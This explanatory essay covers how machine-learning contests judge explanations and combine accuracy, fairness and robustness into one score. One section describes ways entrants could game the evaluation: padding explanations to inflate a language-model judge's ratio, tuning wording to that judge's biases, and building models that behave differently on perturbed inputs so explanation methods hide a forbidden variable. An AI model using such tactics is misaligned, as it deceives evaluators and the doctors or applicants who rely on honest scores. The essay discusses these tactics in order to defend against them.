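*An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known entry, which came from Cynthia Rudin's team. Most explanation methods build a second model to account for the outputs of a black box, a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret. Rudin's team instead submitted a model that people could read directly. It divides the 23 variables into ten groups, such as late payments, and assigns the applicant points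 in each group according to fixed thresholds. For example, an external risk estimate below 63 adds 1.799 points. The model converts each group's points into a probability of default and combines the ten probabilities into a final one. An online tool displayed every step.

The team also generated short rules to summarise the model's behaviour. One rule covers 700 past applicants with a low external risk estimate and heavy use of their credit limits, and the model rated all of them high-risk. Chen and colleagues contrast this rule with an explanation such as "too many accounts open", given to a rejected applicant even though the same model accepted someone with just as many.

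The readable model lost no accuracy on this dataset, though this doesn't show that interpretable models match black boxes in general. In slides titled *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?*, Rudin gives it an accuracy of 73.8% and an AUC of 0.806, against 73% and 0.80 for the best black boxes. She puts IBM's winning model, a set of six questions, at 71.8% and 0.62. The 0.62 looks too low, because the data has about as many defaulters as non-defaulters, and on such data a yes-or-no rule with 71.8% accuracy would normally have an AUC of about 0.72.

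Rudin's team didn't win the main prize but received the FICO Recognition Award. According to *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021), a later paper on the same model, experts at FICO evaluated the entry. The main evaluation took reading time into account, which may have favoured an entry with six questions over one with ten groups of variables.

Rudin later told the story as a lesson about the field. We Count's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI*, a summary of an article she wrote with Joanna Radin, describes the goal of the contest as building a complicated black box and explaining it, then adds, "One team did not follow the rules." In a passage quoted in CFA Institute's *Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin complains that hundreds of leading scientists and financial executives had been misled into thinking they must choose between an accurate black box and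 a less accurate transparent model. The team's 2018 paper is milder, describing the guidelines as asking for explanations but not necessarily for a model that is interpretable throughout. In it, Chen and colleagues wonder whether they had served FICO's customers more than FICO, which might prefer to keep its formula secret. A FICO vice president drew a different lesson, saying the winners had shown that complex algorithms can be explainable too.

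### Checking explanations with a language model

Organisers can't have experts score thousands of written explanations. CHIMERA-Agent, a 2026 medical contest, uses a language model for most of this work. Entries make a prediction about each patient and explain it in writing. The prediction counts for half of the leaderboard score and the quality of the reasoning for the other half. Two tasks score predictions by AUC. The third, on how soon a cancer returns, uses a similar measure of whether the entry ranks patients in the right order.

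To score the reasoning, the language model splits the explanation into separate claims and checks each of them against the data fields in the patient's record:

reasoning score = supported claims / all claims detected

If an explanation makes ten claims and the record supports eight, it scores 0.8, minus an additional penalty for any claims that are invented or contradict the record. This check is useful because an explanation that cites a test result the patient never had could badly mislead a doctor. But it may also mark down correct claims, since a true statement about the patient counts as unsupported if it isn't in the record.

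The organisers call this measure faithfulness, but it measures how well an explanation agrees with the patient's record, not with the model's computation. An entry could, like the X-ray network, base its prediction on the word "portable" in an image, then list the patient's age, blood results and tumour grade as its reasons. The explanation would score 1.0 because every claim is true, even though none of these facts influenced the prediction. To test whether a stated reason mattered, an organiser would have to change that fact in the input, run the model again and see whether the prediction changes.

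If the language model's scores proved unstable in a pilot, the organisers planned to switch to a weighted sum of text-similarity measures, which count things like shared medical terms and shared strings of words. These measures are easy to reproduce but handle negation badly. For example, "The scan shows spread to the bone" and "The scan shows no spread to the bone" share nearly all their words and medical terms.

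Clinicians review explanations only from the entries with the highest automatic scores, the top three in two tasks and the top five in the third. They judge whether the reasoning is clinically plausible, coherent and free of spurious claims. Their scores don't change the leaderboard but help decide the final winner.

### How entrants can game the stand-ins

Entrants can make a model look simple by moving its complexity somewhere else. Pavão notes that code length is a poor measure of simplicity because a short program can call external packages that do the work. Something similar happened at SRBench without any intent to cheat. In one task, the organisers added noisy variables that each stood for part of the true formula, such as a product of three other variables. At the hardest level, the best-scoring formula used three of these noisy variables. Each counted as a single component, so the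 formula was shorter than the true one but less exact.

Faithfulness is hard to verify from outside. Organisers can measure how often an explanation model gives the same output as the model it explains, but Rudin's arrest-prediction example shows that the two can agree while using different variables. She adds that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, and the reader doesn't know which.

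Another common method changes the inputs slightly and records how the output responds. Many of the altered inputs are unrealistic, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history. An entrant could build a model that detects these inputs and uses only permitted variables on them, but uses a forbidden variable for real applicants. The explanation method would then report only the permitted variables. Organisers can make this harder by testing with pairs of realistic cases that differ in one respect. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) cites several studies for the broader warning that explanations can give "misleading or false characterizations" of black boxes, and adds that they can give black boxes unwarranted authority.

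If experts judge how plausible explanations are, entrants gain by telling them what they already believe. Entrants also gain if they can choose the examples. Rudin criticises researchers for showing explanations only for images that the model labelled correctly, which makes both the model and the explanation method look better than they are. The organiser can prevent this by drawing the cases at random and including some of the model's mistakes.

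A language-model judge has to score whatever text the entrants write, so they can raise a ratio like CHIMERA-Agent's by padding. If an entrant adds 30 correct but pointless restatements of the patient's record to the explanation with eight supported claims out of ten, the ratio rises from 0.80 to 0.95. If the organisers simply average the two halves of the score, this padding adds as much as raising the AUC from 0.70 to 0.85, which would be a very large improvement in a medical model. A cap on the number of claims would limit padding, but an entrant could still reach the cap with safe claims.

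Entrants can also tune their wording to a language-model judge. Pavão warns that when one model evaluates another, the judge's biases may affect the result. A team with access to the same or a similar model can try hundreds of phrasings and keep those most likely to be accepted. This would also reveal any bias towards long or confident answers. The organiser could keep the judge's identity secret, use several different judges or have people check a random sample of decisions.

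### Testing explanations on people

The most direct way to address these problems is to measure what happens when people use the model. *The AI/ML Wars* (2022) quotes Babic and colleagues, who argue that regulators of medical AI should worry less about explanations and more about how a system performs "in the hands of its intended users", as shown by well-designed clinical trials. In a contest, the organiser could randomly assign doctors to work with or without an entry's explanations and compare their decisions. Padding an explanation with irrelevant facts would then waste the doctors' time without improving their decisions. But a very accurate model may score well in such a trial even if nobody understands it, because doctors can copy its answers. To measure the value of the explanations separately, both groups need to see the model's predictions.

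Juries are cheaper and can consider qualities the organiser didn't anticipate. Pavão reports that entries in the Job Candidate Screening Challenge predicted personality traits from short videos and explained each prediction in words. Experts in psychology, recruitment and machine learning judged the explanations. A jury can also award its own prize, as in a 2015 physics contest. Using several jurors and not telling them which team wrote which entry would avoid two weaknesses of the SRBench track, though the jurors could still believe an explanation that is plausible but wrong.

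A third approach asks people to forecast the model's behaviour. Two groups see the same sample of the model's inputs and outputs, but only one gets the explanations. Both then predict what the model will do on new cases. If the group with explanations is right 85% of the time and the other 70%, the explanations have improved accuracy by 15 percentage points. An invented explanation about the lungs would not help anyone predict a model that responds to the word "portable". An entry that gives the same answer in every case gains nothing either, because both groups soon forecast it perfectly.

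Forecasting still doesn't show whether the model's reasons are good, and it is labour-intensive. To distinguish an entry whose readers forecast correctly 85% of the time from one whose readers do so 82% of the time, an organiser needs roughly 1,200 forecasts per entry, even if every forecast is independent. At 30 forecasts per person, that is 40 readers per entry, so most contests could use forecasting only for a handful of finalists.

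## How are several measurements combined into one score?

Suppose an organiser has measured accuracy, robustness and fairness for every entry and has one prize to award. Getting from three columns of numbers to a ranking takes four steps:

1. Turn every measure so that higher is better.
2. Put the measures on one scale, usually from 0 to 1.
3. Combine them into a composite score for each entry.
4. Sort the entries by that score.

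The sorting is simple, but each of the other steps can change the winner, as three made-up entries show. Their task has two equally common answers, so random guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.5. In this example, robustness is the share of predictions that stay the same when the organiser blurs the images, and fairness is 1 minus the fairness gap.

| Entry | Accuracy | Robustness | Fairness |
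|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| C | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

A is the most accurate, and B comes second on every measure. C is barely more accurate than guessing, but its predictions are steady and almost equally inaccurate for everyone.

### Making every measure point the same way

Error measures such as the Brier score fall as an entry improves, so the organiser has to reverse them before adding them to accuracy. If a measure runs from 0 to 1, subtracting it from 1 is enough. Costs and waiting times have no upper limit, and for these *PRISM* (2025), a paper on searching financial documents, uses ratios to fixed requirements. It divides the allowed time and cost by the actual time and cost, but divides the actual quality by the required quality, so that a ratio above 1 always means the system did better than required.

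A program that processes many benchmarks has to determine automatically whether higher or lower values of each measure are better. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) checks whether high values correspond to low places in the benchmark's existing ranking, and inverts the measure if they do. A new contest has no existing ranking, so its rules need to state whether higher or lower values are better.

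A weighted sum can mix a measurement where lower is better with one where higher is better. In June 2026 Zindi, an African contest platform, ran a competition on predicting how many goals each team would score at the football World Cup and how far it would get. The information page gave the overall score as 0.60 × RMSE(Goals) + 0.40 × F1(Stage). RMSE, the root mean squared error, is roughly the typical size of a miss, so lower is better. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged cases that are right and the share of real cases that the model finds, so higher is better. Read literally, the formula rewards bad goal forecasts, because a larger error raises the score. Four days after submissions closed, an entrant, skaak (2026), asked in *Scoring this ... how?* whether Zindi would subtract the error or normalise it first.

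### Choosing a common scale

Other entrants pointed to Zindi's *Introducing Multi-Metric Evaluation, or One Metric to Rule them All* (2025), which describes the platform's general method. Zindi normalises every metric and then takes a weighted average. For an error measure, zero is perfect, and the upper bound is the error of the starter notebook, a sample solution that entrants receive at the outset. That amounts to:

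normalised score = 1 − (entry's error / starter notebook's error)

If the starter notebook has an RMSE of 2.0 goals, an entry with an RMSE of 1.5 gets a score of 0.25. An entry with an RMSE of 2.5 would get −0.25 unless the program raises negative scores to zero, but the post doesn't cover negative scores.

The bound also affects the exchange rate, which is how much of one criterion an entry can give up for a unit of another without lowering its overall score. With that starter notebook, cutting the error by 0.1 goals adds 0.03 to the overall score, the same as raising F1 by 0.075. If the organiser had supplied a worse notebook, with an RMSE of 4.0, the same cut would equal an F1 gain only half as large, even though the stated weights would still be 0.60 and 0.40.

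One entrant, yehoshua, had written a program to estimate the leaderboard, and it used min-max scaling instead. This method gives the worst entry on each measure 0 and the best entry 1:

min-max score = (entry − worst) / (best − worst)

Another participant in skaak's discussion objected that these bounds move whenever new entries arrive, and that one extreme entry can squeeze the others' scores together. It can also reverse their order. With min-max scaling, the three made-up entries average 0.33 for A, 0.49 for B and 0.67 for C, so C wins. Suppose somebody then uploads a broken entry with an accuracy of 0.60, a robustness of 0.10 and a fairness of 0.20. It comes last, but it stretches two of the scales, which raises the low scores A and B had on them. The averages become 0.77 for B, 0.76 for A and 0.67 for C, so C drops from first place to third although none of the three entries has changed.

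Fixed reference points, which the organiser chooses in advance, prevent this, but they can be crude. ML4CFD, a 2024 contest on predicting the airflow around wing profiles, set two thresholds for each measure and awarded 0, 1 or 2 points. The design paper, *NeurIPS 2024 ML4CFD Competition* (2024), reports that a simple baseline model scored no points for an error of 0.209 in one component of the air's velocity, because the limit was 0.2. In a test under unfamiliar conditions, it scored a point for an error of 0.1996 in the other component. A team that cut its error from 0.19 to 0.11 would have gained no points, since the next threshold was 0.1.

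A piecewise-linear curve removes these jumps. The organiser assigns scores to a few raw values and joins the points with straight lines. Suppose a raw value of 0.40 is given a score of 0.10 and 0.95 is given 0.90, while 0 and 1 stay the same. Raising the raw value by 0.02 then adds 0.005 to the score from a starting value of 0.30, 0.029 from 0.60 and 0.04 from 0.95. The organiser can make progress count most where it is most useful, but has to justify every bend in the curve.

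### Which formulas let a strength offset a weakness?

The three entries' measurements already run from 0 to 1, so the organiser can combine them without rescaling them. The table compares five methods using equal weights, where a, r and f stand for accuracy, robustness and fairness. The winning score is in bold.

| Method | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | (a + r + f)/3 | 0.740 | 0.780 | **0.800** |
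| Product | a × r × f | 0.386 | **0.472** | 0.459 |
| Geometric mean | (a × r × f)^(1/3) | 0.728 | **0.779** | 0.771 |
| Minimum | smallest of a, r, f | 0.600 | **0.740** | 0.520 |
| Gate, then sum | (a + r + f)/3 if a ≥ 0.7 | 0.740 | **0.780** | excluded |

In a weighted sum, strengths on other criteria can offset any weakness at a constant rate. C wins, although nobody would want to use it, because it is 0.32 behind B on accuracy but 0.38 ahead on the other two criteria together.

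A trade-off between speed and accuracy decided the ML4CFD competition. *NeurIPS 2024 ML4CFD Competition* (Yagoubi, Danan and colleagues, 2025), an analysis of the results, reports that speed counted for a quarter of the score in two of the three categories, or 17.5 of the 100 points overall. The organisers also scored the conventional simulation program that had produced the correct answers, and it got 82.5, full marks for everything except speed. The winning entry, which was built to approximate that program's output, ran about 160 times as fast and scored 84.68. That ranking might suit an engineer screening thousands of wing shapes, but probably not one checking the final design.

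When scores are multiplied together, a low score on one criterion reduces the whole result. The product is hard to interpret, because an entry that scores 0.8 on all three criteria gets 0.512. The geometric mean ranks entries in the same order and gives that entry 0.8. *VAHBench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that generate long videos, uses the geometric mean for this reason. It gives the example of one entry that scores 0.6 on all three criteria and another that scores 1, 0.75 and 0.05. Both average 0.6, but the second has a geometric mean of only 0.335.

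The weighted sum, the geometric mean and the minimum all belong to one family, the power means, and so does the harmonic mean that SRBench used. With n criteria and equal weights, the formula is:

M_p = ((x₁^p + … + x_n^p)/n)^(1/p)

Setting p to 1 gives the ordinary average, and −1 gives the harmonic mean. The result approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p falls towards minus infinity. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026), a review of how to rank countries by wellbeing, gives a formula for how much of one criterion makes up for a loss on another. With equal weights, making up for a small loss on criterion j takes (x_k/x_j)^(1−p) times as much of criterion k. If C loses another 0.01 of accuracy, it needs 0.01 more fairness to keep its ordinary average, about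 0.019 to keep its geometric mean and about 0.036 to keep its harmonic mean. No amount of fairness would restore its minimum. As p falls from 1 to 0, the winner changes from C to B at about 0.26, and the measurements don't determine which side of that value an organiser should choose.

The choice of method hardly matters for many entries. When da Silva Vieira and colleagues applied 17 methods to ten fictitious countries, most produced similar rankings. The methods disagreed mainly about countries that were strong in some respects and weak in others. The methods that derive their weights from the data also produced rankings that differed from the rest.

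Another advantage of the geometric mean is that multiplying one criterion by a constant doesn't change the ranking, because it multiplies every entry's score by the same factor. According to *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026), a paper on measuring processor speed, choosing a different baseline can change the ranking under an arithmetic or harmonic mean, but not under a geometric mean.

Moving the zero point, however, can change the winner. If the organiser scores a fairness gap of 0.5 as zero, fairness becomes 1 − 2 × gap, and the three entries' fairness scores are 0.40, 0.52 and 0.96. Their overall geometric means are then 0.60, 0.69 and 0.77, so C wins.

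Min-max scaling gives the worst entry on each measurement a zero, and a single zero makes the whole geometric mean zero. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which compares how efficiently organisations use language models, therefore replaces zeros with a floor of 10⁻⁹. This prevents the calculation from failing, but an entry with a zero on any measurement still scores close to zero overall. With this floor, B gets 0.43, C 0.001 and A 0.000001. A floor of 0.01 would raise C to 0.22, so the choice of floor also affects how far apart the entries are.

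With the minimum, a high score on one criterion can't offset a low score on another, but as *VAHBench* points out, improving any criterion other than the weakest doesn't raise the combined score. If B raised its accuracy from 0.84 to 1, its score would stay at 0.74.

A minimum score, or gate, is the simplest way to exclude entries like C. Pavão recommends a mild version, in which organisers drop entrants who don't beat the baseline methods supplied with the starting kit. With a stricter gate, chance can decide whether an entry passes. If the gate is an accuracy of 0.7, measured on 1,000 test examples, the standard error is about 0.014, and an entry whose true accuracy is exactly 0.7 fails about half the time. Among entries that pass, strengths can still offset weaknesses. An entry with an accuracy of 0.70 and C's robustness and fairness would average 0.86 and beat B easily.

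### From a photograph of a weld to a score out of 100

The 2025 Welding Quality Detection Challenge combined several of these methods. It came out of Confiance.ai, a French research programme on trustworthy AI for industry. IRT SystemX, which had also run ML4CFD, organised the contest with support from Renault and offered a first prize of €4,000, according to its *Kick-off of the Welding Quality Detection Challenge Confiance.ai* (2025).

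Entries had to classify photographs of welds in car bodies as OK, KO (defective) or UNKNOWN, and an inspector checks every weld that isn't marked OK. The contest's overview, *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge*, reports that 500 of the dataset's 22,851 images show defects, so an entry that always answered OK would be 97.8% accurate. Defects are even rarer in Renault's larger collection, appearing in 1.4% of about 114,000 images, according to the European Trustworthy AI Foundation's *Renault Welding inspection*.

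Instead of counting errors, the organisers gave each outcome a cost, which they list in *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol*:

| | Answer KO | Answer OK | Answer UNKNOWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weld is defective | 26.4 | 3,000 | 41 |
| Weld is fine | 30 | 0.4 | 20 |

A missed defect costs 100 times as much as a false alarm. Leaving aside an extra factor for how critical each seam is, OK has the lowest expected cost when the probability of a defect is below about 0.7%, UNKNOWN when it is between 0.7% and 41%, and KO when it is above 41%. For 1,000 welds with 22 defects, always answering OK costs about 66,400, always answering KO about 29,900 and always answering UNKNOWN about 20,500. A perfect entry costs a little under 1,000.

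The scoring program then turns the cost into a performance score:

performance = (0.4 × e^(−cost) + 0.6 × F1) / (1 + 12 × ln(1 + t))

Here t is the time the model takes per image. The contest's *FAQ* sets a limit of 1/12 of a second and explains that the organisers use the 95th percentile so that brief problems with their own hardware don't count against an entry. If t is in seconds, an entry at the limit loses almost half its performance score.

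Performance is one of six attributes in the final weighted sum:

| Attribute | Weight | What the organisers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.30 | Cost and F1, reduced for slow answers |
| Robustness | 0.25 | F1 under increasing blur, brightness changes, rotation and shifts |
| Detection of unusable images | 0.20 | AUC for separating unusable images from usable ones |
| Uncertainty | 0.15 | Money saved by using the model's probabilities, times a factor for calibration |
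| Generalization | 0.05 | Cost and F1 on types of weld that were not in the training data |
| Drift | 0.05 | Cost and detection of unusable images as image quality slowly declines |

Before adding up the attributes, the program rescales them with a piecewise-linear curve. On most attributes, an entry that always answers UNKNOWN gets about 10 out of 100, and an entry with about 3% errors gets about 90. Some rescaling was clearly necessary, because an entry that rates every image as equally usable has an AUC of 0.5, which would otherwise have earned it 10 of the 100 points.

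An entrant could not have reproduced the score from the published formulas. In the cost table, even a perfect entry has a positive cost, which makes e^(−cost) less than 1. Yet a perfect entry scores 100, so the program must adjust the cost first. The formula for the money saved has the wrong sign, so a saving makes the uncertainty score negative. Calibration on defective welds has a weight of 0.8 in the text but 0.2 in the formula. These may all be mistakes in the documentation rather than the program, but teams had to guess how the program calculated the score.

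The weighted sum also dilutes the factory's most important requirement. The European Trustworthy AI Foundation states that a photo of a defective weld "must never be classified as OK", which is a pass-or-fail requirement. In the contest, the cost of errors directly determines 12 points through performance, 2 through generalization and 2.5 through drift, before any rescaling. It also has some influence through uncertainty. Once the cost is high enough that e^(−cost) is close to zero, further missed defects hardly lower that term. F1 falls with every missed defect, but it weights misses and false alarms equally.

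Researchers at Confiance.ai had seen problems with weighted sums before the contest. In *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment*, Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues (2023) compare combining criteria to combining "oranges and apples" and object that a weighted sum assumes the criteria are independent. In the welding contest they overlap, since a model that copes well with blur gains on robustness and probably also on drift. Mattioli and colleagues suggest the Choquet integral, which gives weights to groups of criteria as well as to single ones, so two overlapping criteria can count for less than the sum of their weights. In a follow-up, *Leveraging Tropical Algebra to Assess Trustworthy AI*, Mattioli, Gonzalez and colleagues (2024) combine robustness, uncertainty and monitoring using an arithmetic that replaces addition with taking the larger or smaller of two numbers.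 The contest still used a plain weighted sum, perhaps because entrants can easily see how much each attribute counts.

### Trying the formula on entries with known faults

The organisers revised the scoring on 13 June 2025, using feedback from a warm-up round. They replaced precision, the share of flagged welds that are defective, with F1 as the main measure of performance and robustness. If a defect counts as the positive case, an entry could have reached a precision of 1 by flagging one obvious defect and missing all the others. They also added the piecewise-linear rescaling, adjusted the weights and extended the drift test, in which defective welds had been too common.

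IRT SystemX's *Terms & Conditions* allowed changes to the formula until the main phase began, which was scheduled for 14 April. If it began on schedule, teams had already been tuning their entries to the old formula for two months when the formula changed. However, the rules also included a general right to make modifications.

To check the new formula, the organisers wrote artificial prediction files whose faults they knew and scored them, as *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol* reports:

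| Artificial entry | Score |
|---|---|
| Perfect | 100 |
| 0.5–1% classification errors, 1% errors on unusable images | about 95–99 |
| 2.5–5% classification errors, 5% errors on unusable images | about 90 |
| Always UNKNOWN | about 10 |
| Random, always KO or always OK | very low |

Any organiser can copy this test because it needs no trained models, and it catches the crudest degenerate entries before a contestant finds them. The always-OK entry ranks last, as it should, despite its accuracy of nearly 98%.

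But the artificial entries in this table are either good at everything or bad at nearly everything, so almost any sensible formula would put them in this order. An earlier demonstration compared two versions of a realistic entry, one with added safeguards and one without. They tied on performance and generalization, and the version with safeguards did better on everything else, so almost any sensible formula would rank it higher too. A harder test would use lopsided entries like A and C, on which the formulas disagree. The organisers could have scored one entry that never misses a defect but fails on blurred images and another that misses defects but handles blurred images well, then asked Renault's inspectors which they would rather work with.

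The organisers appear to have published neither a final ranking nor a post-mortem. The only reported outcome is in the European Trustworthy AI Association's *Empowering European Industry with Trustworthy AI engineering* (2025), which says that the trust score rose from 30 to 85 over more than a thousand submissions. If the 30 dates from before the June revision, some of the rise may come from the new scale. The 85 is also hard to interpret without the six attribute scores. An entry would get 85 if it scored 70 on robustness and 90 on every other attribute. It would also get 85 if it scored 50 on performance and 100 on every other attribute, but then it might be failing to detect defects.

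## How much accuracy should a gain in fairness or robustness be worth?

Any formula that ranks entries on several criteria sets an exchange rate between them, intentionally or not. In a weighted sum, the rate is the ratio of the weights. Suppose a medical screening contest scores entries by 0.7 × accuracy + 0.3 × fairness, where fairness is 1 minus the gap in detection rates between two groups. An entry that narrows the gap by 0.10 gains 0.03 points, so its accuracy can fall by up to 0.03/0.7, or about 0.043, without lowering its total score. Among 10,000 patients, that is about 430 more errors. If the worse-served group includes 100 sick people, raising their detection rate by 0.10 finds ten more of them. An organiser who thinks weights of 0.7 and 0.3 are sensible may still be unwilling to accept 430 more errors to find ten more sick people in that group.

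A weighted sum trades fairness or robustness against accuracy at the same rate for every entry, but in a product, as in the geometric mean, the rate depends on the entry's scores. A gain of 0.01 in fairness then offsets a loss of 0.01 × accuracy/fairness in accuracy, which is 0.013 for entry A in the earlier example and 0.005 for entry C. Squaring accuracy in the product doubles its weight and halves these losses.

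People who build indices to rank countries have struggled for decades with how large a gain on one measure should make up for a loss on another. The OECD and the European Commission's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) warns that weights in sums and geometric means express these trade-offs, although most people take them as measures of importance. It also calls weights "essentially value judgements", whichever method produces them.

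### Comparing things that share no unit

Accuracy and fairness have no natural unit in common, but that doesn't by itself make every rate between them arbitrary. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, distinguishes incommensurable values, which no common unit measures, from incomparable things, which can't be ranked at all in the respect that matters. Values can be incommensurable without being incomparable. For example, nearly everyone would choose a screening model with an accuracy of 0.95 and a fairness gap of 0.03 over one with an accuracy of 0.55 and a gap of 0.02, without needing a common unit.

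Some pairs of options are harder to rank. The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, neither of which seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. *Incommensurable Values* (Andersson and Hsieh, 2025), an article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out this small-improvement argument and the replies to it. Raz concluded that the careers can't be ranked. Chang thinks such options may be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Others, including John Broome, reply that "better" is vague, as "bald" is, or that we don't know enough about the options.

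An organiser can run the same test on two finalists. Suppose one has an accuracy of 0.90 and a gap of 0.08, while the other has an accuracy of 0.87 and a gap of 0.03, and the jury can't choose between them. If the first entry's accuracy rose to 0.901 and the jury still couldn't choose, the two were never tied. A composite score cannot represent this, because if the two entries had equal scores, the extra 0.001 would always break the tie.

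So a contest certainly faces incommensurability, but it faces incomparability only in close cases, if at all. Even then, a reasoned choice may be possible. Andersson and Hsieh describe Amartya Sen's view that a justified choice only has to be no worse than any alternative, which would let the jury pick either finalist but not an entry that is worse than one of them. Chang is stricter and holds that nothing can justify a choice between truly incomparable options. She also insists that one thing is only ever better than another in some respect, so a jury may be unable to say which model is better overall but still able to say which would better serve a clinic with one radiologist.

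Fixing a rate anyway can prevent a series of choices that leaves the chooser worse off. Someone who switches freely between options that can't be ranked may move from a good legal career to a musical one, then to a slightly worse legal career than the first. A hospital that reran its contest every year with a new jury could end up with a worse model in the same way, unless it used a fixed formula and the same test each time. A composite score is a stipulated currency, which Chang notes Aristotle hinted might do for practical purposes, even though he denied that money measures all value.

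### Equal weights, unequal influence

Even when the rate is carefully chosen, a criterion's influence on the ranking also depends on how widely the entries differ on it. If an organiser gives accuracy and fairness equal weight but the entries differ widely only in fairness, fairness will mostly determine the ranking.

| Entry | Accuracy | Fairness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.755 |
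| E | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.800 |
| F | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.865 |
| G | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.900 |

The final order is simply the order on fairness, and deleting the accuracy column would not change it. Effective weight expresses this as a number:

effective weight = covariance of (weight × criterion) with the total score / variance of the total score

In the table it comes to about 1% for accuracy and 99% for fairness.

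Whether that is a fault depends on what the organiser wanted. If 0.01 of accuracy is worth 0.01 of fairness, G deserves to win, and accuracy has little influence because the entries are nearly equal on it. If the organiser meant accuracy to decide half of the ranking, the formula has failed. Dividing each column by its standard deviation would give both criteria an effective weight of 50%, and F would win. But 0.01 of accuracy would then be worth 0.09 of fairness, a rate that nobody chose and that depends on who entered. Accuracy differences of at most 0.03 would also decide half of the ranking, although each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.009 on a test set of 1,000 examples. It seems better to choose the exchange rate on its merits and publish the effective weights with the results.

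Correlation between criteria has a similar effect. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) gives the example of a university dean who averages scores for publications, teaching and administration after giving all three the same spread. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 and neither is correlated with publications, the squared correlation with the final score is 0.66 for teaching but only 0.23 for publications. A researcher could fairly complain that teaching counts nearly three times as much as publications.

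Paruolo and colleagues then measured each component's importance in real indices as the share of the variation in the final score that would disappear, on average, if that component were held fixed. In the 2009 Human Development Index, enrolment in education had a weight of 11% and GDP per capita 33%, but their measured importance was 81% and 84%. The components of that index correlate so strongly that the weights are, in their words, "little more than cosmetic". In the Sustainable Society Index, two components had the same weight, but the measured importance of one was about two thirds and of the other about a tenth. Changing the weights often can't fix this. For the 2009 Human Development Index and two university rankings, Paruolo and colleagues could match measured importance to stated importance only by making some weights negative, which would penalise countries or universities for doing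 well.

Contests can create the same overlap by running several similar tests. If an organiser averages accuracy, fairness and four robustness tests, robustness gets two thirds of the weight. *FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that carry out financial tasks, calculates its headline score as the plain average of nine measures. A language model scores six of them, so its scores carry 67% of the weight. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) describes a leaderboard that averages eight tests of models that interpret images. Two of the tests share questions, so each shared question counts twice.

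The European Commission's handbook advises caution about cutting the weight of criteria because they correlate. In one index of how well countries had adopted the internet, the share of firms that were online and the share that had a website had a correlation of 0.88, but they could still be separate achievements. Likewise, two robustness tests may correlate because good models pass both, and a factory may need a model that passes both.

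### Where weights can come from

Equal weights are the usual default. In *Weighting methods*, a set of training slides for the European Commission, Kovacic notes that they are easy to explain and can be used when nobody knows or agrees on anything better. But they still determine how much accuracy a gain in fairness is worth, and that amount changes if the organiser measures fairness on a different scale.

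Statistical methods derive the weights from the scores themselves. The most common, principal component analysis, finds the weighted combination of criteria that captures the most variation, which favours criteria that are correlated. Kovacic shows that in the European Skills Index this method lowers the weight of the component least correlated with the others to 0.23, whereas balancing the components' influence would mean raising it to about 0.40. In a contest where accuracy and robustness rise together and fairness varies independently, fairness would get the smallest weight, however important it was.

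Asking experts to weight the criteria brings value judgments back into the scoring. In one method, each expert divides 100 points among the criteria. In another, experts compare two criteria at a time, rating how much more important one is than the other on a scale from 1 to 9, and their answers are checked for consistency. In an example from Kovacic, an expert rates the second criterion three times as important as the first, the first five times as important as the third, and the second seven times as important as the third. The first two answers imply that the second criterion is 15 times as important as the third, which contradicts the expert's third answer and is beyond the top of the scale.

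Experts also disagree about weights. For a tool that measures rural poverty, 42 experts from ten countries divided up points to set the weights, and the Chinese experts' weights for ten components were very different from everyone else's. Averaging such answers may produce weights that none of the experts would defend.

Both methods ask about importance in the abstract, and the question "Is fairness more important than accuracy?" has no definite answer until somebody states how much of each is at stake. Swing weighting does so. For the entries in the table, the organiser would proceed like this:

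1. Imagine an entry with the worst value on both criteria, an accuracy of 0.90 and a fairness of 0.60.
2. Ask the jury which it would rather raise to the best value, accuracy to 0.93 or fairness to 0.90. Suppose it picks fairness, and give that swing 100 points.
3. Ask how much the other swing is worth by comparison. Suppose the jury gives it 40 points.
4. Divide each number by the size of its swing. Fairness gets 100/0.30, or 333 points per unit, and accuracy 40/0.03, or 1,333.

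The weights are therefore 0.8 for accuracy and 0.2 for fairness, although the jury thought the fairness swing mattered more. F now beats G by 0.904 to 0.900. The drawback is that a contest has to publish its formula before the entries arrive, when the real ranges are still unknown. The organiser can estimate them from baseline models or an earlier edition, and the rate stays valid if the estimates are wrong, provided the jury cares about each 0.01 equally.

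Weights can also come from the costs of errors. The welding contest weighted a missed defect 100 times as heavily as a false alarm, a ratio a carmaker can estimate from the costs of repairs and recalls. Such costs determine how to weigh one type of error against another, but not whether ten missed patients in one group are worse than five in each of two groups. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these questions. It estimates what each decision is worth to the lender and, separately, to the applicants, because a refusal may do more harm to someone with few alternatives. A third measure scores how the benefits are spread across groups.

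Gupta and colleagues propose showing everyone concerned which combinations are attainable before anyone chooses one. On German credit data, a lender using a separate approval threshold for each group could keep about 98% of its maximum benefit while doing nearly the best possible for the worst-off group. Removing all inequality between the groups cut the lender's benefit to below 75% of the maximum. People who had committed to strict equality in advance might have reconsidered after seeing those figures. A contest could offer a similar preview by publishing the results of a warm-up round before setting the weights.

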